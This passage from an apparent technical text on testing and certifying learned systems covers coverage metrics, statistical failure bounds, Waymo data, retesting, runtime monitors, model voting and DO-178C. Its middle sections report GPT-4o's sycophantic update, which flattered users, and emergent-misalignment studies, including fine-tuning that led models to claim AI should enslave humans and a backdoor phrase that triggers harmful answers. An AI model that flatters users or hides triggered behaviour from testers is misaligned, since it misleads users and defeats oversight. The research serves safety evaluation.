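*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMa. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than noisy inputs did, so the coverage measures mostly reflected whether an input was new. Guiding the search for adversarial inputs by coverage produced only about 3 to 5 percent more of them. The measures worked better for checking whether a test set was varied, succeeding in 26 to 30 of 33 configurations, depending on the kind of variety.

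Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) offer a likely reason for such results in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. A neuron, unlike a program's variable, has no clear meaning. If a neuron responds to both dogs and rain, activating it with a picture of a dog does not test how the network handles rain. Boiten's claim that coverage of these systems is meaningless is well supported for coverage inside the network.

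### Covering the conditions of use

Testers can also measure how much of the operating domain their tests cover, without looking inside the model. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every driving situation, but that testers of conventional systems have the same problem and have developed methods for it. One method, common in the car industry, sorts each aspect of the input into classes, much as the insurer's specification did.

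The number of combinations again grows quickly. Ten conditions, such as weather, light and type of road, with four values each, have 4¹⁰ (about a million) combinations. Pairwise coverage needs far fewer tests, because it only requires every pair of values from two different conditions to occur together at least once. There are 45 pairs of conditions with 16 pairs of values each, or 720 pairs of values in all, and one test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. These tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as darkness, a wet road and a closed lane. According to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the European aviation regulator EASA expects test data to achieve pairwise coverage and to match the conditions the system will meet in use.

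Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center aimed to cover every combination of operating conditions in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026). Their example is VerticalCAS, a system under development that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in altitude (divided into 100 ranges), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 ranges each), the time until they are closest (60) and the previous advice (9). Together these have 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers reduced the number to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and leaving out the previous advice.

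Physical limits then ruled out more combinations. The aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, or 533 feet in 10 seconds, and a near miss means coming within 100 feet. So with 10 seconds left, an encounter with more than 633 feet between the aircraft cannot become a near miss. Removing these encounters, and those in which the aircraft are moving apart, left 76,416 combinations. Almost two million data points from earlier simulations fell into only 2,001 of them, or 2.62 percent, which gives a tester a list of the other 74,415 to simulate.

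However, most of the reduction came from the two simplifications rather than from physics. The list contains no encounters with a climbing intruder. A network that takes the previous advice as an input may also make errors after one piece of advice but not after another. A combination counts as covered after a single test, even if the network gave the wrong advice. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient.

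If a model takes camera input, a single category such as "rain at night" contains an unlimited number of scenes. Checking domain coverage can show that nobody tested the model in rain at night, but it can't determine how many such tests are enough.

### What a clean set of tests shows

Statistics can answer that if the tester picks cases at random. Suppose a model fails on a share p of the cases it meets in use, and a tester draws n cases from the same mix. The chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, the tester looks for the p at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

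(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 random tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 cases. This means that a model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing. One failure in the 3,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3 in 3,000 to 4.7 in 3,000, two failures raise it to 6.3 in 3,000, and three raise it to 7.8 in 3,000.

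Bensalem and colleagues define the failure rate more exactly, weighting each input the model gets wrong by how likely that input is to come up in use. IEC 61508, a general safety standard, calls this quantity the probability of failure on demand.

The formula does not include the number of possible inputs, which was Boiten's reason for calling such testing a drop in the ocean. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. In the same way, 3,000 random tests are as informative about a model with 10¹⁴⁶⁶ possible inputs as about one with a million. The tester doesn't need a measure of coverage either. Testing can bound the model's average failure rate, which for many uses is what people need to know, though it cannot show that the model has no faults.

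The bound depends on how reliably the judges catch wrong answers. If they miss one wrong answer in ten, the bound rises to 3.3/n, and judges who share the model's blind spots will miss far more.

### Asking the same question again

A tester also has to allow for language models that choose their words at random. If such a model answers a prompt wrongly one time in twenty, the chance that it answers correctly ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The tester needs 59 repeats for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If a million users each send that prompt once, about 50,000 will get a wrong answer.

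One correct answer therefore proves little, as Boiten argued. But the 3/n rule also applies to repeated runs of the same prompt, so 60 correct answers in a row give an upper bound of 5 percent on the failure rate for that prompt. The repeats should use the deployed product's settings, because a test with the randomness switched off does not measure what users get.

A tester who can judge only 3,000 answers can best measure the average failure rate by asking 3,000 random prompts once each, because each answer is then an independent sample of what users receive. Asking 50 prompts 60 times each gives a lot of information about those prompts but little about any others. Repeats are worthwhile for prompts where even an occasional failure would be serious, such as a question about the safe dose of a medicine.

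### Failures too rare to sample

The rule requires very long tests when failures must be rare. A common requirement for the most critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would mean running the system for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered a popular shortcut, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a vote among their outputs. The combined failure rate is tiny if the versions fail independently, but showing that they do would also take an impractical amount of testing.

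In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which asks what to expect from a system that has already run for t hours without failing. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

Judged by testing alone, a system that has run without failure has only an even chance of running for as long again without one. Makers of conventional aircraft software add evidence from its specifications, design and code, though Littlewood and Strigini doubted that even this could justify claiming a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. A neural network provides much less of this additional evidence, so its assessor depends more on tests.

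Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. For 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, this would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's fatality rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles.

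Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. In late October the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, put the total above 300 million, according to the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 (*Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026).

A fleet that has driven 275 million miles meets Kalra and Paddock's standard only if nobody has died. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury, regardless of fault. Its figures imply three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The fleet would need 435 million miles to meet the standard if one person died in those crashes, and 578 million if two did.

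The evidence is already strong for deaths and serious injuries combined. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of 7.8/271.3, or about 0.029 per million miles, a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21. A large enough fleet can therefore test for harms that seemed impractical to test for in 2016, but it exposes the public to the system while the evidence is being collected. Fleet testing still can't show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Even at an average of only 10 miles an hour, 300 million miles is 30 million hours of driving, a hundredth of the hours needed to show that rate.

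### Changed conditions and deliberate attacks

A random sample represents only the mix of cases it came from. Suppose a delivery robot meets fog in one case out of 1,000, and its camera model fails on a tenth of the foggy cases. Among 3,000 random tests, about three will be foggy, and the model will probably pass them. The tester correctly reports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Then the company sends the robot to a harbour where 30 percent of cases are foggy. The model now fails on 3 percent of all cases, which is 30 times the reported bound. Testing the model on 30 foggy cases would have had a 96 percent chance of revealing the problem. This is the best reason to combine random sampling with coverage of the operating domain, by taking a separate sample in each condition that matters.

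Averages over real driving can hide the same kind of difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But in Austin, one of the four cities, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures for Austin, which run to June 2026 and count only crashes with injuries, are much better, at 0.52 per million miles against 3.25. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so none of these figures predict how they would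 do on an unmapped mountain road.

Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, not at random. A prompt that ordinary users would send once in a billion times adds almost nothing to the average failure rate, but someone who finds it can use it every day and publish it. Attackers can also keep trying. If a model refuses a harmful request 95 percent of the time, a person who sends it 14 times is more likely than not to get an answer. Testers therefore have to search for failures as an attacker would. If they find none, they have learned only that people with their skill and time did not succeed. The 3/n rule does not apply, because their attempts were not a random sample.

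Boiten's image therefore fits failures that are extremely rare or that someone is looking for. For a model that sorts parts on a production line under steady conditions, a few thousand random tests are good evidence.

### Changing anything changes everything

All of these bounds apply to one fixed model, but Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software. A strict assessor would start counting again with each version. A new version would need to drive 3/0.21, or about 14 million miles, without a serious crash to show that its rate of such crashes is below the human benchmark. The fleet passed 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz, and had 271 million by the end of June, so it drives up to 17 million miles a month. At that rate, a version would have to stay unchanged for about a month to show this for serious crashes, and for more than 16 months to show it for deaths.

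Engineers of ordinary software rarely retest a whole program after a change. If they change only the car module of the insurer's program, they test that module and the code that joins it to the rest, and keep their earlier results for the other modules. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google explained that this does not work for trained models because "changing anything changes everything", a problem they call entanglement.

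Suppose a model estimates the temperature of a room from two equally accurate thermometers. Training gives each a weight of 0.5. Someone then replaces the second with a cheaper one whose errors have four times the variance. After retraining, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The first thermometer is unchanged but now has more influence on the estimate, so if it gets stuck, the resulting error will be 60 percent larger than before. Sculley and colleagues apply the principle to changes in the training settings and the choice of data as well as to inputs.

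When a developer trains a second model to correct a first model's mistakes, the second model's corrections depend on those mistakes, so improving the first model can make the whole system worse. The photo captions became worse in the same way after researchers corrected the list of objects.

A better average can hide new failures. Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy on 10,000 cases from 90 to 92 percent. It may have fixed 200 cases and broken none, or fixed 700 and broken 500. Users who relied on the model for those 500 will see the update as a fault. Sijie Yan and colleagues call such cases negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). They reduced the number by training the new model to imitate the old one, especially on cases the old one had got right. Retraining a model with the same recipe but a different random seed also produces negative flips, so some of the 500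 may have nothing to do with the developer's changes.

### Two changes with unexpected effects

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter its users. It praised poor ideas and reinforced people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began returning users to the previous version within days. Its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

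The update combined several changes, including newer data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model flatter users more. In particular, the user ratings weakened the influence of the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

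Testing each change alone is reasonable for a program with well-separated modules. But if an entangled model has five changes, there are 26 ways to combine two or more of them, and testing each change alone covers none of these combinations. At a minimum, the tester has to examine the combination that the company will release.

OpenAI did test the new version. It did well on the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery among the evaluations it used to decide on a release, and it went ahead. More tests of the same kinds would probably not have helped, because people often like flattery. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy.

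Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a change with a much narrower purpose can also affect behaviour broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and does not mention the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Yet when they asked the new model open questions unrelated to programming, its answers sometimes included dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. About 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of questions were of this kind, while the original model gave none.

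The effect depended on what the examples implied. In one comparison, the code was just as insecure, but the user had requested it for a computer security class. Models trained on those examples did not change in this way. Testing the code alone could not have distinguished the two sets.

Later work suggests why the effect spreads. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with morally dubious characters in its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened this pattern. Strengthening it artificially in the original model also produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made them behave better. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found such a pattern in one fine-tuned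 model and removed it from others trained on different bad examples, which greatly reduced their harmful answers too. The training seems to have changed something that many kinds of answer share, instead of adding a separate habit of writing insecure code. In Wang's experiments, training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

### How to retest

Regulators set rules for which updates need a new assessment, but a developer needs a testing routine for every update. The developer should first freeze the exact checkpoint and settings for release and write down what result will count as a pass. It should then run three kinds of test that complement one another.

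A fixed regression set contains failures that the developer has already found and repaired, cases the model must never get wrong, and examples of every important condition in the operating domain. The tester has to run the whole set after every change. If the model's answers vary randomly between runs, the most serious cases need dozens of repeats. The set is good at catching old faults that return, but it can miss any fault that nobody has written a test for, as OpenAI's tests missed flattery. It also loses value with reuse. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a process in which the developer keeps the verification data independent of the training data and returns to an earlier stage if the model fails. Each time the developer goes back and reuses the same cases, the next model fits them a little better, and the score becomes a weaker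 measure of performance on other cases.

The tester therefore also needs a fresh random sample from recent use, which gives a new 3/n bound for the new checkpoint. This sample can miss rare failures, and it doesn't cover conditions that have not yet arisen in use. Testing more candidates also raises the chance that an unacceptable one passes. If a developer tests 20 unacceptable candidates, each with a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The report on the successful candidate should therefore include the number of other candidates that failed.

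In a per-case comparison, the tester runs the old and new models on the same inputs and looks at where their outputs differ. People need to judge only the differences, so the tester can use a large collection of unlabelled cases. If the outputs differ on 3 percent of 100,000 cases, people can judge those 3,000 or a random sample of them. Suppose that on 10,000 labelled cases the new model fixes 500 and breaks 300. The net gain is 200, with a standard error of √(500 + 300), or about 28, so the improvement is real. The tester should still read the 300 new failures. If many of them are night scenes, the update has made the model worse at those scenes, which the average does not show.

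This comparison can miss any mistake that both models make. It is also harder for free text, because two answers will almost always differ in wording. Comparing two runs of the old model first shows how many differences arise by chance. Someone then has to decide which differences matter, and the result depends on what they look for. The users in OpenAI's trial, who were in effect comparing the two versions, seemed to like the worse one.

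All three kinds of test should go well beyond the purpose of the change. A tester who checked Betley's model only on programming tasks might have noticed the insecure code but not its harmful answers to open questions. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only if a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. This model also gave harmful answers to the open questions when the phrase was present, but behaved normally without it. Even a tester who ran broad tests would almost certainly have passed the model if they did not know the phrase.

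## Building a system in which some parts can be checked

Engineers who cannot divide a model into testable parts can still divide the system around it or the task it performs. The network stays opaque, but some of the claims people care about no longer depend on it.

### A monitor that can take over

The Simplex architecture backs up a capable but unverifiable controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for vehicles and robots that use large models. A separate, simpler runtime monitor checks the actions the learned controller proposes and can hand control to the fallback, which brakes, hovers or slows down.

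Suppose a delivery robot travels at up to 2 metres a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Its laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest object ahead ten times a second. The robot covers at most 0.2 metres between measurements, and stopping from full speed takes 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre. The monitor lets the network drive while the measured distance is above 1.2 metres, and otherwise applies the brakes.

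The robot then cannot hit a stationary object ahead, as long as the scanner measures correctly and the brakes work. Engineers can test the scanner, the brakes and the monitor separately. The argument holds for any network, so the developer can retrain the network every week without repeating the argument. Boiten would accept such systems in this kind of limited role.

Only the claim about collisions now rests on the verified part. Delivering the parcel still depends on the network, and with a bad one the robot may brake repeatedly and make little progress. The system also needs a safe fallback, such as stopping, which is possible for a delivery robot but not for an aeroplane in flight.

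The monitor can check a distance because engineers can specify what distance is safe. Suppose a car must also slow down for people waiting to cross, and only its camera network can recognise them. If the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor receives a description of an empty kerb and approves the speed. It could catch the mistake only if it had a rule for recognising pedestrians, which nobody can write. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the reasoning that follows such an omission can be formally correct and still reach a wrong conclusion about the actual street.

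A monitor could instead react when the network's estimated uncertainty is high. Engineers would have to choose the threshold from tests, so Zheng and colleagues treat the monitor as empirical evidence rather than a guarantee. Engineers could also add a second network to detect pedestrians, but it helps only if it detects those the first one misses.

### Working out what the network must get right

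Engineers can sometimes calculate how wrong a network can be before the system around it becomes unsafe. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for a version of TaxiNet, a 24-layer network for taxiing aircraft. The network uses a camera picture to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller steers by these estimates. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

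The proof has two halves. The first shows that the controller and the aircraft are safe as long as the network's estimates satisfy some assumption. A program derives the weakest assumption that works, which rules out only estimates that could lead to an accident. The second half has to show that the network satisfies this assumption.

In the simplest version, the aircraft is left of the line, near it or right of it, and points left, straight or right, which gives nine combinations. Suppose it is on the right and pointing right. If it continues straight, it leaves the taxiway, and if it turns right, it exceeds the permitted angle, so it has to turn left. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates:

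- on the right, pointing right (the truth)
- on the right, pointing straight
- near the line, pointing right

The network can therefore make either of two mistakes here without harm, but the other six estimates are unsafe. This specification for the network comes from what the controller requires, so nobody had to define what a taxiway looks like.

Requiring the network's estimates to be safe rather than exact also makes a large difference to the test results. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was on the right, the network recognised this 60.2 percent of the time. When the aircraft was pointing right, it recognised that 51.6 percent of the time. If these errors are independent, as their model assumes, then when the aircraft is both on the right and pointing right, the network's estimate is fully correct in only 31 percent of cases but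 safe in 74 percent. The 26 percent that are unsafe are still far too many, but a tester who demanded exact answers would also have counted many harmless errors as failures.

Nobody can prove the second half, because that would require a mathematical description of every picture the camera might take. But a tester can check the network against the derived specification on pictures where the aircraft's true position is known. Engineers can also build a monitor that stops the aircraft when an estimate violates the assumption. The monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and the aircraft. It needs no second camera, because in the model the starting position and the commands so far determine where the aircraft is. A real aircraft can slip on a wet surface, and the position the monitor relies on would then be wrong.

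The monitor also stops the aircraft too often. The chance of a stop approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though it rises more slowly when the network is more accurate.

Zheng and colleagues want to use such contracts for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many tasks. A contract for a perception model would state the units and coordinates of its output, its uncertainty, and the conditions under which its output should be reliable. The model would also need a way to answer "unknown". If a new model satisfied the old contract, engineers would not have to verify the rest of the system again. This is a research agenda, and someone would still have to test each new model as a whole to check whether it satisfies the contract.

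### Separate stages or one driving network

A driverless car can use one network for everything or, in the traditional design, a separate stage for each job. Perception lists the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses a path. Testers can give the planner millions of invented object lists, without any pictures, and check each path against traffic rules. They can also compare predictions with what drivers in recordings did next, and measure how many pedestrians perception misses at night. After a crash with a pedestrian, the stored lists show whether the pedestrian was missing from them or the planner failed to account for her.

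An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into a path or steering commands, and training adjusts the whole network to improve the driving. It can use information that a list of detected objects would lose, such as the fact that a pedestrian listed as "standing, 12 metres" is looking at her phone. But a tester can judge only the driving, which requires real roads or very realistic simulation. Dean Pomerleau's network was of this type, and nothing in its output showed that it steered by the grass. If it had also had to mark the edges of the road, a tester could have compared its markings with the real edges.

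Dividing a system into separate stages does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. Learned stages can depend on one another's mistakes, as in the photo-captioning system. Zheng and colleagues also note that a series of decisions can break a safety rule even when each one is plausible on its own.

Companies have moved towards end-to-end training. Tesla said in its 2024 release notes for version 12 of its driving software that a single network for city streets had replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Waymo said in December 2025 that it trains its system end to end but keeps intermediate outputs, such as objects and road features, and uses a separate layer in the car to check the planned paths.

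Intermediate outputs help a tester only if the driving depends on them. A network might mark every pedestrian correctly on a screen but steer using information that bypasses those marks. This would be a hidden channel, like the shared memory in the insurer's program. An assessor can look for one by deleting a pedestrian from the intermediate output and checking whether the planned path changes.

### A million moves without an error

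An engineer can also divide the task into steps small enough to check easily. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one error per 1,000 moves would make about 1,000 errors.

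They used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI, for each move. The call received a strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new positions. The system repeated each call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, all wrong votes go to the same alternative and the votes are independent, the right answer wins with probability

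1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With one error per 1,000 answers and k = 2, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a million steps, so the full solution to the puzzle would probably contain an error. With k = 3, it picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps, and the chance of any error in the solution is about 0.1 percent. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

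Their evidence for independence is weak. They ran 10,000 steps twice and found none that the model got wrong both times. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that double errors occur on fewer than 3 in 10,000 steps, whereas independence would mean about one in a million. In the full run, one step needed 18 rounds of voting. When they accepted very long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two that independence predicts. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors.

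Voting also makes a step worse if the model usually gets it wrong. If p is 0.4 and k is 3, the right answer wins only 23 percent of the time. *LEAD* (2026) found a related limit in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Even with 32 votes per step, accuracy was limited by how reliably the model could carry out the move it had chosen.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. Most work does not come divided so neatly, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined failed runs of agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks. The median error entered 18 percent of the way through. In 72 percent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. An independent judge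 who read that evidence, or a recheck of the agent's beliefs against its surroundings, could have caught many of the errors.

Where a rule exists, checking the model's output against it is better than voting, which only compares the model's answers with each other. In the puzzle, an ordinary program can confirm that a move is legal and that the new positions follow from it.

### Why models fail together

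Two models that each fail on 1 percent of cases fail together on 0.01 percent only if their errors are independent. Suppose that 2 percent of cases are hard for both models, and each model fails on half of the hard cases and on no others. Each model still fails on 1 percent of all cases. Even if the models have nothing else in common, so that their errors within the hard cases are independent, both fail on a quarter of the hard cases. That is 0.5 percent of all cases, 50 times the rate expected if their errors were independent across all cases.

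Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption with human programmers. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without discussing it. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers, using 23 models and three programming languages. In both experiments, a program had to pass 200 tests before it went on to a million more.

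| | Students, 1986 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |

The students made similar mistakes without talking to one another. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

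Voting still helped the AI-written programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one program, and discarding it would have lowered the single-program average to 173. Ron and colleagues also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. In 10,296 of those groups, at least two of the three programs never failed, so the majority was always correct.

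Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33 percent. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. More accurate models may therefore be worse at checking one another. When one model marked the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them.

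A majority vote among models can do worse than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote cannot reliably identify which one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that a rule that picks one of the models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong, so no such rule could score above 98.4 percent here.

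Asking the same model again is weaker still. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that calls to one model make independent errors because they use different random seeds. But the same model with the same prompt tends to repeat its systematic mistakes whatever the seed, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026). That paper gives a formula for how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

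effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth only 2.6 independent votes, and no number of votes is worth more than about 3.3 (1/0.3). *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar result. In its model, which was fitted to the votes of 28 language models, even a very large committee keeps making some errors.

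Redundancy is more useful as an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 ran two programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings and disconnected the system if they disagreed. A Swedish railway system turned the signals red if its programs disagreed. Suppose the two models above are compared in this way and give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of their joint failures. The comparison then misses errors on 0.3 percent of cases, down from 1 percent for one model alone, and raises an alarm on 1.2 percent. The rate of missed errors is still 30 times the 0.01 percent of cases in which both models would fail if their failures were independent, even counting cases where they give different wrong answers.

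### Letting AI write the program

A few lines of ordinary code can solve the Towers of Hanoi, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. For tasks like this, a developer can use a model to write a program, then deploy only the program. The program can have modules, each with a specification and tests, even though the model that wrote it has no such modules.

The launch program shows how well this can work. The students of 1986 spent an average of about 48 hours each on reading, design and debugging. In 2026, AI systems made 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 passed all of the next million. By the 3/n rule, passing a million random tests puts the failure rate below 3 in a million for inputs like those tested.

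The faults in the other programs were also easy to locate, because the specification divides the decision into 15 separate conditions. Most faults were in two of them, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the first circle has a radius of 5.05 and the second a radius of 1. A developer can correct the function that calculates the circle and retest it on its own.

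Tests could miss such a fault if they included no points of this kind, but a proof would not. Zheng and colleagues describe a cycle in which a model writes a program and a separate tool tries to verify it against the specification. If verification fails, the model receives the error or a counterexample and tries again. Nobody has to trust the model, because the tool accepts only programs it can verify. The tool must be correct, but it is much smaller than the model and doesn't change with each new model.

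A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. In two other conditions of the launch program, the text didn't make clear which of two ways to compare angles was right, and rounding made them give different answers in borderline cases. A proof would have confirmed whichever reading the specifier chose. Zheng and colleagues warn that if a model also writes the formal specification, the specification may be consistent but still not describe what people wanted, so someone who understands the task has to read it.

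This approach suits tasks with exact rules, such as calculating a tax or an insurance premium, but does not help with tasks that lack them, such as finding cancer in a scan. Even for those tasks, AI can write the conventional parts of the system, including the monitor and the fallback controller, and engineers can verify those parts before trusting them to override the network.

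## Making the case for certification

Before new software flies on an airliner, its developer has to convince an aviation authority that it is safe enough. Developers usually do this by following DO-178C, a 2011 standard that American and European authorities accept. Under DO-178C, engineers trace every part of a program to a requirement, which nobody can do for the weights of a neural network. Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices have each had to look for other evidence.

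### A reason for every line

Suppose an airliner needs an alarm that sounds if it gets close to the ground with its wheels up. Engineers start with a high-level requirement: sound the alarm within one second if the height is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not down. From this they derive low-level requirements, which must be so detailed that a programmer can write the code without further information. One of them might say which sensor to read and how often. The programmer then writes a line such as

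if height < 500 and not gear_down: sound_alarm()

Reviewers check that every requirement has led to code and that every line of code serves a requirement.

Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests ran. This measurement, called coverage, is useful here mainly because it reveals behaviour that no requirement calls for. Suppose the program contains a line that silences an alarm in some rare situation. If no requirement mentions it, the tests probably never run it, and it shows up as a gap in coverage. Someone then has to delete the line or write the missing requirement and have its safety assessed.

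How much of this a developer must do depends on how bad a failure could be:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Every statement, every decision both ways, and each condition's effect on its decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every statement, and every decision both ways |
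| C | Major, with much more work for the crew or some injuries | Every statement |
| D | Minor | The high-level requirements only |

DO-178C attaches no failure rate to any software level. When an authority approves level A software, it does not ask for a failure rate and instead accepts that careful people checked every step.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Now suppose the software is a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. The developer can still write a high-level requirement, for example that the network must correctly mark the corners of the runway in 99.9 percent of images taken in daylight and within three miles of the runway.

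The next step down, to low-level requirements, already fails. These requirements should tell the programmer what to write. The developer can specify the number of layers, and that each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The code for this is short and easy to trace. But the weights, which determine what the network does, don't come from any requirement. In the two-weight network, w₁ became 1.4 because of one training example, the step size and the value of the other weight.

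Tracing weights back to requirements also fails, because a reviewer can say only that each weight affects every requirement a little. If the network has learned to respond to the approach lights instead of the runway, no separate line of code does this, so the reviewer has nothing to question and no gap in coverage reveals the error.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, also states that the low-level design, which the machine developed, is not directly traceable to what the function needs.

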